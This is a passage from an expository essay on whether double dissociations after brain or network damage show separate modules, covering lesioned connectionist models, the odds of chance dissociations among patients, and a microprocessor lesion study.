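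They trained the network on 2,280 nouns and 946 verbs, of which only 26 nouns and 122 verbs were irregular. They then damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time starting from the intact network and removing a random 3% of its connections. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, 3% is about 1,740 of the 58,000 connections. Because the undamaged network already made mistakes, they expressed each score as a percentage of the score before damage.

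The scores varied widely even though every lesion was the same size. Scores on regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve, with most lesions causing a moderate loss and a few causing a slight or severe one. Those on irregular nouns formed a similar curve with a different average. The two scores were only partly correlated, so some lesions spared irregular nouns and harmed regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett call these opposite cases the "expected tails of a standard bell curve".

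They make the same point about hospitals. A neurologist on an emergency ward sees many head injuries with unremarkable effects, but the patients described in journals are the exceptions. These patients show what brain damage can do, which may differ from what it usually does.

The experiment is better evidence that these cases exist than that they are common. Juola and Plunkett set no threshold for a dissociation and did not count how many lesions produced one. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so losing one of those 20 lowered its adjusted score by five percentage points. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training at which the network performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. When they compared irregular with regular verbs, they found hardly any lesions that left the network much better at irregular verbs. Bullinaria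 (2003), in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, attributes such swings in performance to networks that are too small for their task.

A later study puts the frequency much lower. Plunkett and Bandelow (2006), in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, again damaged a single-route network that inflects nouns and verbs, and found both single and double dissociations. But their model predicts that chance double dissociations between regular and irregular forms should be "extremely rare", though much more likely when researchers test only a few items.

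### How many patients it takes

A simple calculation shows how both predictions can hold. Suppose a test has 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, as Plaut and Shallice's did, and damage leaves each word, concrete or abstract, readable with probability 0.5, independently of the others. On average, a patient would read 10 words of each kind.

Some patients will do much better on one kind. The chance that a patient reads at least eight more concrete words than abstract ones is

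p = P(X − Y ≥ 8) ≈ 0.0083

where X and Y are the numbers of concrete and abstract words the patient reads. That is about one patient in 120, and another one in 120 will have an equally large gap in favour of abstract words. The chance of finding at least one patient of each kind among n patients is

1 − 2(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − 2p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that no patient has the gap in one particular direction. Subtracting it once for each direction removes the groups with neither kind of patient twice, so the last term adds them back once. The result is 0.6% for 10 patients, 32% for 100 and 97% for 500.

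One of these patients might read 14 concrete words and 6 abstract ones, and the other the reverse. The usual statistical tests offer little protection against mistaking this chance crossover for a real pair of opposite deficits. For either patient, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.026 that a gap this large, in either direction, would arise if a word's category made no difference, which is below the conventional 5% threshold. But the test assumes that the researcher chose the patient before seeing the scores, and here the researcher picked the two most extreme patients out of a hundred.

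The crossover argument fails here because damage does more than reduce a single quantity. Two patients with equally severe damage lose different words.

Comparing more pairs of categories, such as nouns with verbs or living things with artefacts, raises the chance of finding a double dissociation, just as seeing more patients does. With 100 patients, the chance of at least one is 32% for a single comparison and 98% for 10 independent comparisons. Juola and Plunkett note that chance dissociations can occur as easily between arbitrary groups of words as between meaningful ones.

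Milder damage makes large gaps rarer. If each word survives with probability 0.9, about 7 patients in 100,000 show a gap of eight words in a given direction, because most patients lose only a few words in total.

Longer tests reduce the risk of selective deficits arising by chance even more. With 100 words in each category and a survival probability of 0.5, the same percentage gap is 40 words, and the chance of a gap that large in a given direction is about 1 in 130 million. Screening 500 patients would almost never turn up such a case.

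### When similar words fail together

Words do not fail independently, because similar words share connections in a network with distributed representations. A lesion that harms "mint" will often harm "tint" as well. Suppose each category consists of groups of five words that survive or fail together. The table shows how this changes the chance of a gap of at least 40 percentage points.

| Words in each category | Gap in a given direction, per patient | Both kinds among 20 patients | Both kinds among 100 patients |
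|---|---|---|---|
| 20, independent | 0.8% | 2% | 32% |
| 20, in 4 groups of five | 14% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 100, independent | under 1 in 100 million | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100, in 20 groups of five | 0.8% | 2% | 32% |

If the 100 words in a test fall into groups of five that fail together, the test is no better than one with 20 independent words. How good the test is depends on how many separate failures were possible, which a researcher can't tell from the length of the list.

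Similarity between the categories has the opposite effect. If a lesion tended to remove both members of a pair such as "tart" and "tact", the concrete and abstract scores would fall together. If both members always failed together, there could never be a gap between the two scores.

Whether words fail independently or together also affects what a gap means. If they fail independently, a patient who loses 14 abstract words has no general problem with abstract words, and a new list would probably show no gap. If abstract words tend to fail together because they share connections, the patient may have a general problem with them, which a longer list would confirm. That deficit would be real, even though chance determined which connections the injury hit. But it wouldn't show that the damaged place is dedicated to abstract words, since a lesion of the same size in the same place could have spared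 them.

Chance does not explain Plaut's main result, however, which is that damage to two different places produced opposite average gaps of 27 and 14 percentage points. In the independent model, the standard deviation of the gap is about 16 points for a single lesion but only about 2 for the average over 50 lesions. Even with groups of five, the standard deviation of the average is only 5 points. The difference between the places is therefore systematic, while the opposite deficits from damage to the same place may be due to chance.

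### A network with no hidden layer

In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) repeated the reading experiment using a network with fewer parts that could take on separate jobs. Its 51 letter units connect directly to its 113 semantic units, with no hidden layer between them, and every semantic unit connects to every other. There are no separate clean-up units. After a word's letters switch on, activation circulates for ten steps.

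They used 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, with meanings based mainly on Plaut and Shallice's features. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights for 40 passes through the list. For the lesions they used the versions saved after 25 passes, when the networks first did about equally well on both kinds of word. They made ten copies of each and treated the 100 copies as patients. In one experiment they removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meanings, and in another the same shares of the connections among semantic units.

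They measured performance by the distance between the meaning the network produced and the correct one:

d = √(Σᵢ (oᵢ − tᵢ)²)

Here oᵢ is the activation of semantic unit i and tᵢ is its correct value, so a larger distance means a worse response.

After damage to the letter-to-meaning connections, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. It made little difference which of the ten trained networks a copy came from. After damage among the semantic units, the networks did worse on concrete words, with a few borderline exceptions at low levels of damage. Damage in the two places therefore had opposite effects on average, as in Plaut's network, even though this network had fewer parts.

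Malharin and colleagues also claim a double dissociation from damage to the letter-to-meaning connections alone, but their criterion is very lenient. They plotted each network's error on concrete words against its error on abstract words and drew a line where the two are equal. They counted a double dissociation if networks fell on both sides of the line, however small the differences between the two errors.

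Chance alone can easily satisfy that criterion. Suppose that each damaged network has a 95% chance of doing worse on abstract words and a 5% chance of doing worse on concrete ones. Among 100 independent networks, the chance that at least one does worse on concrete words is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the damage affected both kinds of word equally on average, a double dissociation would be practically certain. Showing anything comparable to PW and CAV would require setting a minimum gap and counting the networks that exceed it in each direction.

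The same leniency makes the result for the semantic connections more impressive, because almost no network did worse on abstract words even though a tiny gap would have counted. The two kinds of word seem to differ consistently in how much they depend on those connections. Malharin and colleagues describe this as a division of labour and a partial modularity that emerged in training.

Using distance as the measure may exaggerate this difference, because concrete words have more features to lose. If damage switched off every semantic unit, the distance would be √18, or about 4.2, for a word with 18 features and √5, or about 2.2, for a word with five. The measure cannot explain the average result for the letter connections, however, where abstract words did worse despite having fewer features.

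Another problem is that the word list has 60 concrete words and only 20 abstract ones. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the average over the abstract words varies about 1.7 times as much as the average over the concrete ones. This alone would push some networks across the line. The imbalance also affects training, since each pass adjusts the connections among semantic units for three times as many concrete words as abstract ones, and these connections may therefore serve concrete words better. Malharin and colleagues acknowledge that their word list may have produced the specialisation.

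Training on equal numbers of each kind would separate the two explanations. Plaut and Shallice used equal numbers, and severe damage to their clean-up connections also hurt concrete words more, so the imbalance is probably not the only cause. But changing the training patterns can be enough to reverse a deficit. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes a model of word meaning that, after damage, had more trouble naming either animals or artefacts, depending on the patterns used to train it.

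### Ruling out chance in patients

Anyone who reports two patients with opposite deficits should also report how many patients they or their colleagues screened and how many pairs of abilities they compared. In the example with 20 independent words, a shared system has a 0.6% chance of producing such a pair among 10 people and a 97% chance among 500. The same pair is strong evidence against a shared system if 10 people were screened, but almost no evidence if 500 were.

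Patients who were not selected for unusual scores give a better idea of what is normal after brain damage. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, used the records of a hospital in Rome that had tested every patient at risk of a language disorder over three years. Researchers had reported opposite deficits in naming objects and naming actions in several languages, but among 157 patients in Rome the two scores correlated at 0.84. No patient scored a standard deviation above average on one test and a standard deviation below on the other, though nine or ten would be expected to if the two abilities were unrelated.

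The correlation between two scores also determines how surprising a given gap between them is. When both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation. For naming objects and actions this is 0.57, so a gap of 1 is fairly unusual. A gap of 1 is ordinary for repeating and understanding sentences, where the correlation was only 0.35 and the gap's standard deviation is therefore 1.14.

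Bates and colleagues drew an ellipse that should enclose 90% of the patients if the scores for naming objects and actions follow a normal distribution with the observed correlation. About 16 of the 157 patients should then have fallen outside it, and 10 did. Patients with unusual gaps between the two scores were therefore no more common than a single distribution would predict, and treating an extreme patient from this group as a special case would require further evidence. The result doesn't prove that naming objects and naming actions depend on one mechanism, since two mechanisms that strokes usually damage together could produce the same distribution.

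Unreliable tests add false cases of selective deficits. If scores change a lot from day to day, the correlation between two tests falls and large gaps between them become common. Researchers should therefore report how many items they used and test the patient again. Repeating the same list shows whether the gap is stable, but not whether the problem extends beyond those words, because a patient who has permanently lost 14 of 20 abstract words will fail the same 14 again. A second list of different words, matched for difficulty, tests whether the deficit covers the category.

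Patients can also be compared with healthy people of similar age and education, some of whom have uneven abilities too, as Goldberg does in his two languages. John Crawford and his colleagues developed tests that compare the gap between a patient's two scores with the gaps in a control group. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* uses this method to compare language with number skills in people whose brain damage had impaired their language. The method works poorly when the tasks are so easy that healthy people rarely make mistakes, since their scores are then little help in judging which task is harder. Bates and colleagues therefore prefer a large group of patients as the reference. Comparing a patient with healthy controls shows whether the gap might have existed before the injury, while comparing them with other patients shows whether it is unusual after an injury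 of that kind.

These checks may strengthen the evidence for some dissociations. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, which places single cases within a series of 64 patients, gives the example of people who lose knowledge about living things after herpes encephalitis, a viral brain infection. Researchers first described this deficit in individual patients and later found it in group comparisons, in which people with semantic dementia did not show it.

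## Whether the effect survives in larger networks

The networks that have shown opposite deficits so far are small. Plaut and Shallice's had only ten intermediate units between letters and meanings, whereas a stroke can kill millions of neurons. The main objection from within network modelling, from John Bullinaria and Nick Chater, concerns this difference in size. In 1995 they reported that small networks trained on rules and exceptions showed opposite deficits, but larger ones always lost the exceptions first. If that holds generally, opposite deficits are once again good evidence of separate parts.

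### When one unit acts as a module

Doubts about small networks began with the earliest examples. In Charles Wood's 1978 network, removing either of two units damaged the memory of one pattern. Bullinaria describes the units in such models as acting like modules. Nobody designed them to specialize, but the network is so small that the memory of one pattern can depend on a single unit.

Bullinaria and Chater produced the same effect on purpose in 1993. Their network had 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units, and it learned to copy a string of eight 0s and 1s. The exception was a sub-rule that required it to flip the last three digits if the first four were all 1s or all 0s. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 followed the sub-rule. The table shows some of the strongest dissociations they found in a typical network.

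| Damage | Errors on rule items | Errors on sub-rule items |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Remove one connection from the input | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove another connection from the input | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Multiply all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The pair of hidden units and the pair of connections both give a crossover, but Bullinaria and Chater found that the crucial units did nothing identifiable on their own. The network had about twice as many hidden units as it needed, which was still too few to stop single units from mattering a great deal. Weakening every connection equally harmed only the sub-rule.

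Some of the apparent dissociations had nothing to do with learning. When Bullinaria and Chater tested 10,000 networks with completely random weights, 806 performed differently on the two kinds of string at the 1% significance level, where about 100 should have. This is probably because the test treats errors as independent. Strings that follow the sub-rule resemble one another, so a network tends to get them right or wrong together, as with the groups of words that share connections.

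### Learnt first, lost last

For his later simulations, Bullinaria used a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. It learned two sets of 100 regular items and two sets of 10 irregular ones. For regular items, each output digit was a copy of a particular input digit, and one input indicated which of two such schemes applied. For irregular items, the correct output was random. One regular set and one irregular set appeared 20 times as often in training as the others.

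Bullinaria counted an output as correct if it was above 0.9 when it should be 1, or below 0.1 when it should be 0. This requires the output unit's total input, S, to be above 2.2 or below −2.2, respectively. The further S is beyond the threshold, the more damage the network can take before that output becomes wrong.

Training pushes S outwards in small steps. For a connection from a hidden unit with activation a to an output unit with activation o and target t, the change in weight after one item is

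Δw = η (t − o) o (1 − o) a

where η is a small constant. A frequent item causes this change more often, so the network learns it sooner. Regular items help one another, because whatever strengthens the path from an input digit to its copy is useful for all of them. The changes for irregular items partly cancel, since one item may need an output to be 1 where a similar item needs it to be 0.

The steps also shrink as an answer improves. If the target is 1, the factor (t − o) o (1 − o) is 0.125 when S is 0, but only about 0.00004 when S is 5. Items the network learns late can therefore slowly catch up, but they usually still have smaller margins when training stops. In Bullinaria's network, frequent regular items ended up furthest from the threshold and rare irregular items closest to it.

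Damage then undoes learning in roughly the reverse order. Suppose that a lesion removes hidden units at random and leaves a share α of them. If the network is large, the average contribution of the remaining units hardly changes, so S falls to about αS. An answer survives as long as

α|S| > 2.2

An item with an S of 10 survives until 78% of the units are gone, while an item with an S of 4 fails after 45%. The pattern is much the same if the lesion removes connections or weakens all the weights. Random noise in the weights can raise or lower S, but the items nearest the threshold still tend to fail first.

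This explains why the larger networks showed no crossover. If two damaged copies differ only in α, the copy with the higher α gets every item right that the other does, so it does at least as well on any group of items. In this respect, α works like the single resource in Shallice's argument.

The account also fits some patients well. When Bullinaria's reading model gets an irregular word wrong, it usually gives the regular pronunciation, because that is the nearest alternative. People with surface dyslexia make the same kind of error, reading "pint" to rhyme with "mint".

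### How much one unit contributes

The rule that S falls to αS only works if no single unit matters much. Bullinaria checks this with a contribution ratio, which is one unit's input to an output unit divided by the total input:

C = wⱼaⱼ / Σₖ wₖaₖ

Suppose that four hidden units contribute 9, −6, 4 and −2 to the input of an output unit whose activation should be 1. The total is 5, which gives an activation of 0.99. The ratio of the first unit's contribution to the total is 9/5, or 1.8. Removing that unit leaves −4 and an activation of 0.02, so the answer is wrong. Another item may depend on the second unit in the same way, and removing the second unit would damage that item instead.

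If 100 units contribute 0.05 each, the total is also 5, but every ratio is 0.01. Removing any one unit leaves 4.95, so the network still gets the item right. It fails only after more than half of the units are removed.

Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the regular and irregular items, then measured 10,000 contributions in each network and compared each contribution with the total it belonged to. Very few contributions were larger than their totals in the 100-unit network, but many were much larger in the 30-unit network. He concluded that avoiding artefacts of network size takes a surprisingly large number of hidden units, tens or even hundreds of times the minimum for the task.

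That is a demanding standard, and Plaut and Shallice's ten intermediate units can hardly meet it.

### Large contributions that cancel

Small ratios are not sufficient, however, because many small losses can still add up in an unpredictable way. The amount of variation depends on how far the contributions differ from one another. If a lesion removes a random share f of n contributions, the remaining total has a standard deviation of about

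s √(n f (1 − f))

where s is the standard deviation of the individual contributions. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, this can be big compared with the total even though each contribution is tiny.

The network that draws loops and spirals shows what follows. Ganis and Chater spread each link of a simple circuit over many links, whose strengths together set the feedback. They give two examples of strengths that add up to 1:

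- 0.2, −0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.2
- 1, −5, 6, 2, 3, −3, 4 and −7

Each list can be enlarged to 8,000 links by replacing every value with a thousand copies, each divided by a thousand, which keeps the total at 1. A lesion that removes a random 5% of the links lowers the total to 0.95 on average, which is enough to prevent loops. With the first list, the standard deviation of the total is only about 0.005, so practically every lesion abolishes loops and none abolishes spirals.

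With the second list, the standard deviation is about 0.08. About 62% of lesions abolish loops, 18% abolish spirals and the rest abolish neither. Random damage to the same links produces both deficits, although no link contributes more than 0.7% of the total.

Ganis and Chater themselves pointed out that a lesion's effects depend on the typical size of the links and on whether excitatory and inhibitory links are mixed together or separate. If they are separate, a local lesion can remove mostly one kind, and then even the first list can produce both deficits.

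The double dissociations disappeared in Bullinaria's larger networks, which suggests that cancellation was not severe in them. But those networks were trained in a particular way on a particular task, so the result may not hold for others. Adding units makes a network more predictable under random damage only if their contributions don't keep cancelling on a large scale.

### Frequent exceptions and rare rules

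Virginia Marchman had reached the opposite conclusion about exceptions in 1993. Her network, which had 45 input, 45 hidden and 60 output units, produced the past tense of English verbs. According to Bullinaria's account, regular verbs became increasingly vulnerable to damage, while the network learned irregular verbs quickly and kept them.

Bullinaria traces the difference to how often the network saw each verb. Marchman presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, and frequency protects an item just as regularity does. In his own network, presenting irregular items 20 times as often as regular ones was enough for them to overtake the regular items in training and survive mild damage better. He therefore thinks Marchman found a frequency effect and mislabelled it.

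Bullinaria adds, in *Connectionist Dissociations, Confounding Factors and Modularity* (1999), that Marchman's network was close to the minimum size for its task and that she retrained it after damage. Retraining a network with little spare capacity can create, remove or reverse a dissociation, as he and Chater found in 1993. In networks with plenty of spare units, retraining repaired the damage completely.

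To separate the two influences, Bullinaria trained the 100-unit network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often each irregular item appeared relative to each regular one, over five orders of magnitude. At low ratios damage mainly harmed the irregular items, and at high ratios it mainly harmed the regular ones, so he could get any single dissociation he wanted by choosing the ratio.

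Near a ratio of 30, where three-quarters of the training is on irregular items, the same network showed strong dissociations in both directions. Mild damage harmed mostly regular items, and severe damage harmed mostly irregular ones.

One system can reverse the gap between regular and irregular items if the regular items vary more in strength. Suppose that two regular items have S values of 3 and 9, and that two irregular items both have an S of 6. If α is 0.6, the weaker regular item falls to 1.8 and fails, while both irregular items survive at 3.6. If α is 0.3, the stronger regular item survives at 2.7, while both irregular items fail at 1.8.

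This reversal is still a resource artefact, not a crossover, since the more damaged copy never does better on either kind of item. Bullinaria found that removing hidden units and removing connections reduced the two scores at different relative rates. He obtained a true crossover between frequent irregular and rare regular items by comparing a network with light damage of one type to a network with heavy damage of the other. Both types of damage were spread over the whole network, and no part of it was dedicated to either kind of item.

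He stresses how much balancing this takes, and wonders whether it is too unnatural to matter. But he also gives a reason it might happen in language. Mary Hare and Jeffrey Elman argued in 1995 that irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of a language unless people use them often. As a result, English is already partly balanced, with many common irregular words and many rare regular ones.

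Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen, in *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations* (1997), repeated Bullinaria and Chater's simulations but weighted the training items by the actual frequencies of English past-tense verbs. Double dissociations appeared in networks with 100 hidden units and in networks with 600. They were relatively rare in the larger networks, as Gonnerman and colleagues say they are among patients.

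Their one-page report gives no counts, so it does not show how rare or large the dissociations were. Some may have been chance results of the kind that cancelling weights can produce. But the report does show that the disappearance Bullinaria and Chater reported depended on what the networks learned as well as on their size.

Even if we call this a frequency effect, we still cannot infer separate parts from opposite deficits, because a clinician who tests common irregular verbs and rare regular ones could see the crossover. Matching the words for frequency would remove most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it, because nobody knows exactly how often a given patient met each word while learning to read.

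Frequency also does little to explain KT and WB, the two patients with opposite reading disorders. Bullinaria's single-route reading models reproduce KT's surface dyslexia, including the errors, but not WB's phonological dyslexia. Chater also notes that phonological dyslexia is difficult for some network models to explain. The case for more than one component is still strong for this pair of disorders, though Bullinaria notes that the components might work in sequence rather than in parallel.

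### Plaut's two pathways

Bullinaria denies that Plaut's result contradicts Bullinaria and Chater, although it appears to do so directly. In his view, the two places Plaut damaged contribute to different degrees to concrete and abstract words, so damaging them naturally has opposite effects. He says the only remaining disagreement is whether to call the two places modules.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose two pathways feed an output. Item X gets 1 from the first pathway and 5 from the second, while item Y gets 5 from the first and 1 from the second, so both totals are 6. Removing 80% of the first pathway leaves X with 5.2 and Y with 2.0, so Y fails. Removing 80% of the second does the reverse. The share removed from each pathway can vary separately, so a crossover no longer conflicts with the rule for a single α.

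The totals in this example would be the same whether each pathway had ten units or ten million. A larger network would only make the outcome of each lesion more predictable. As a network grows, the results of individual lesions should therefore scatter less, but the opposite averages that Plaut and Shallice found for the two places should remain.

Their actual network is less simple, because its clean-up units work on patterns that the direct pathway has already produced. A much larger version might not divide the work in the same way. With hundreds of intermediate units, the direct pathway might learn to produce exact meanings by itself and leave little for the clean-up units to do. The simpler network of Malharin and colleagues provides some evidence that the location of damage can matter without such a narrow layer. Damage among its semantic units impaired concrete words, whereas damage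 to the connections leading into those units produced deficits of both kinds.

The dispute over the word "module" matters more than Bullinaria implies, because the definition affects what a neuropsychologist may conclude. He points out that Fodor's modules are innate, hard-wired and closed to most outside information, whereas Coltheart's need be none of these, and he would rather modellers avoided the term. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the traditional view that the mind is made up of discrete components, each with a specific function or type of representation. On that view, the patients PW and CAV are evidence for one component for concrete words and another for abstract ones.

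If any two unequally used pathways count as modules, we can correctly infer from the double dissociation that Plaut's network has two modules, although it suggests the wrong job for each. The inference fails if a module must be dedicated to one kind of word, because the network has no such modules.

### Random damage and local damage

Bullinaria's argument covers damage spread evenly across a network. In his networks, every hidden unit connects to every input and every output, and the order of the units is arbitrary. Removing ten neighbouring units is no different from removing ten at random, so local damage in the anatomical sense cannot occur.

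Strokes damage neurons that lie close together, and these often have related functions. When they do, a lesion changes the average contribution, and it may remove most of what one kind of item depends on but little of what another depends on. Bullinaria distinguishes this focal damage from the diffuse damage of diseases like Alzheimer's, and acknowledges that weakening all the weights equally is only a rough substitute for focal damage. His results are therefore a better guide to diffuse disease than to the strokes that caused many of the famous single cases.

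He adds that if the brain arranges meanings in a topographic map, like the one for the visual field, local damage could cause all sorts of deficits for particular categories, including concrete and abstract words. He does not count this as an exception to his rule, because a map is not fully distributed in his sense. But the rule then applies only to systems where position doesn't matter, and few parts of the brain are known to be like that.

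Random damage can also fail to reveal separate modules, as Bullinaria and Chater explained in 1993. They imagined a network that has learned arithmetic, with a module of 100 units for long multiplication, another of 100 for long division, and 200 units for everything else. Removing 40 of the 400 units at random would take about 10 from each of the multiplication and division modules, give or take three, so both abilities would decline together. A lesion of 40 neighbouring units could fall entirely within one module if that module's units lay side by side.

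Large networks with modules should therefore show few double dissociations after random damage, just like large networks without modules. This weakens the case that Bullinaria and Chater made in 1995. The disappearance of double dissociations in bigger networks shows that random lesions to one shared layer are unlikely to cause them, but not that opposite deficits after local damage are a reliable sign of modules.

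Bullinaria and Chater also noted that a double dissociation in a large network could be a counterexample to the inference, or could mean that the network had formed modules during training. They doubted that anyone could tell these apart without relying on double dissociations, because large networks seemed almost as hard to analyse as brains. Researchers have since examined individual units in networks trained on the rule and sub-rule task, which makes it possible to check which explanation is right.

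## Comparing deficits with known internal structure

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, compared the effects of damage with internal structure in small networks trained on the rule and sub-rule task. They removed hidden units one at a time and counted the errors. They also recorded each unit's activation for every input in the undamaged network, grouped the inputs that produced similar activation, and looked for what those inputs had in common. This described each unit's function without relying on the lesions.

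### Units for digits and units for exceptions

Each of their 20 networks had 16 hidden units, and the sub-rule again applied to strings that begin with four identical digits. The table shows the average effect of removing each unit of a network in turn.

| Effect of removing one unit | Units per network |
|---|---|
| Error rate higher on sub-rule strings | 4.75 |
| Error rate higher on rule strings | 3.90 |
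| Error rates within 10 points of each other | 4.75 |
| No errors on either | 2.55 |

The typical network therefore had several units whose loss mainly hurt performance on the exceptions and several whose loss mainly hurt performance on the rule. Any pair with one unit of each kind gives a double dissociation.

In the network that Medler and colleagues describe in detail, ten units each coded a single digit of the input, three detected the sub-rule patterns, and three had no role the researchers could interpret. Removing any of the three sub-rule units left the error rate on sub-rule strings 31 to 50 percentage points above the rate on rule strings. For nine of the ten digit units, removing the unit left the error rate higher on rule strings instead, by 25 to 43 points, while removing the tenth produced no gap. Removing the three uninterpretable units had almost no effect.

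The lesions picked out the right units. Each of the nine digit units handles one digit, but someone who knew only the scores would probably call them the rule system. The network needs each digit for sub-rule strings too, because it has to copy or flip it. Losing a digit may hurt those strings less because their first four digits are all alike, so the units that detect this could help to fill in a missing one. Looking at the wrong answers would help to correct the label, since a damaged network that keeps getting the fourth digit wrong has lost that digit rather than the rule.

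Bullinaria and Chater had found no identifiable role for the crucial units in a network of the same size trained on the same task. The type of unit may explain part of the disagreement. The network that Medler and colleagues analysed in detail used value units, which are most active when their total input is near one value. Such a unit can easily become a detector for one kind of input. A unit with the usual S-shaped function instead stays active for any total well above a threshold.

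### A clean double dissociation with the wrong label

Medler and colleagues also trained networks with nine hidden units on short logical arguments. The arguments used three connectives: "if … then" (if A then B; A; so B), "or" (A or B; not A; so B) and "not both … and" (not both A and B; A; so not B). The table shows how many problems of each kind one network got wrong after losing some of its units.

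| Unit removed | "If … then" | "Or" | "Not both … and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| H2 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| H3 | 67 | 66 | 59 |
| H5 | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| H6 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| H8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing H5 and removing H6 produce a clean double dissociation. Each removal causes 192 errors, all on one kind of problem, with a different kind for each unit, so the two lesions are equally severe and the dissociation cannot be a resource artefact. The natural conclusion is that H5 is the unit for "if … then" and H6 the unit for "not both … and".

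The recordings confirmed this for H6 but not for H5, which responded to both "not both … and" and "if … then". Yet losing H5 did not affect performance on the "not both … and" problems.

A simple code would explain this. Suppose that each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and that the rest of the network reads the connective from H5 and H6 together:

| Connective | H5 and H6, intact | After losing H5 | After losing H6 |
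|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "If … then" | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "Not both … and" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without H5, "if … then" has the same pattern as "or", so the network gets it wrong. "Not both … and" still has a distinct pattern because H6 is on, and the network may well recognise it. Without H6, "not both … and" has the same pattern as "if … then", so the network gets it wrong. The code therefore predicts both deficits and the intact "or" problems, even though H5 separates "or" from the other two connectives. The actual network is more complicated, since removing H1, H2 or H3 also causes many errors. But the example shows how a unit can help code a connective that the network still handles without that unit.

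The deficits were a better guide to each unit's function in a second network, which used the standard S-shaped units. Removing one unit made the network fail many "or" problems but no "not both … and" problems, and removing another did the reverse. Each removal also made it fail many "if … then" problems. According to the recordings, the first unit detected "if … then" and "or", and the second detected "if … then" and "not both … and", which matches the errors. But a researcher who had tested only "or" and "not both … and" would have missed that both units also detected "if … then".

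### How much networks this small can prove

Medler and colleagues conclude that the functions suggested by the deficits were not necessarily the units' actual functions. H5 is enough to show that the two can differ. Medler and colleagues also conclude that lesions can produce a double dissociation only in a network with some specialised parts. This claim is much harder to support because it covers every network, not just the ones they trained.

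Their statistical evidence is a close correlation, in the rules network they describe, between how much a hidden unit's activation varied across the inputs and how many errors followed its removal (R² = 0.78). They measured this variance because they expected a specialised unit to be strongly active for some inputs and silent for the rest.

Variance is an awkward measure of specialisation, however. If a unit is on for a share p of the inputs and off for the rest, its variance is

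p(1 − p)

A unit that codes one digit is on for half of the strings and has a variance of 0.25. A unit that detects strings beginning with 1111 is more specialised, but it is on for one string in 16 and has a variance of 0.06. Removing the digit unit can also cause errors on more strings, because it is on for more of them. Variance and errors would then rise together even if specialisation played no part.

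The correlation was also much weaker in the logic network with standard units, where variance explained only 13% of the differences in total errors and the correlation was not statistically significant. A standard unit can be moderately active for every input. Its variance is then low, but removing it may still cause errors because the units it feeds depend on its steady contribution.

The results for the units without a clear job are also inconclusive. Removing them caused no selective deficit, but it caused hardly any deficit at all, so the network may not have been using them. A better test would be to remove a unit that the network relies on heavily but that has no identifiable job. Bullinaria and Chater thought they had found such units, and damaging them did produce a crossover.

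The networks are also very small. In a much larger network, selective deficits would have to come from losing many units together, and Ganis and Chater's loop-drawing circuit shows that this can happen without specialised parts. The results of Medler and colleagues therefore show that specialisation is one common source of double dissociations in small networks, but they do not show that it is the only source.

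### Transistors that stop one game

Researchers have to work out what each unit in a trained network does, whereas engineers already know what the parts of a computer chip do because they designed it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Their simulation covered all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, the tiny switches it is built from, and was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

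They damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. If the chip then failed to draw the first frame of a game, they counted that game as lost.

| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Any two of the 186 transistors that stop different games form a perfect double dissociation, with one game lost completely and the other still starting up. The simulated chip behaves the same way every time, so chance can't explain the result.

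Jonas and Kording nevertheless call the idea of a *Donkey Kong* transistor "grossly misleading". The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. A game is a list of these instructions, stored outside the processor. The transistors perform small operations that any program might need, such as adding two binary digits. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the selective transistors as parts of generic circuits that only some programs happen to use. These transistors meet the two weaker of the four senses of "localised", because damaging them stops the game and they matter more for it than for the other games, but they are not dedicated to it.

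The published counts also show how much the apparent specificity depends on the choice of games. Across the three games Jonas and Kording tested, an average of 62 transistors per game stop only that game. If they had tested only two games, some of the transistors that stop two of the three would also have looked specific, because one of the games they stop would not have been tested. Averaged over the possible pairs, about 129 transistors would have seemed specific to each game. Adding a third game cut the number by more than half, and further games would presumably reduce it again.

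The test also ends with the first frame, so a transistor whose loss stops no game by then might still be essential a minute later, when the player fires a shot.

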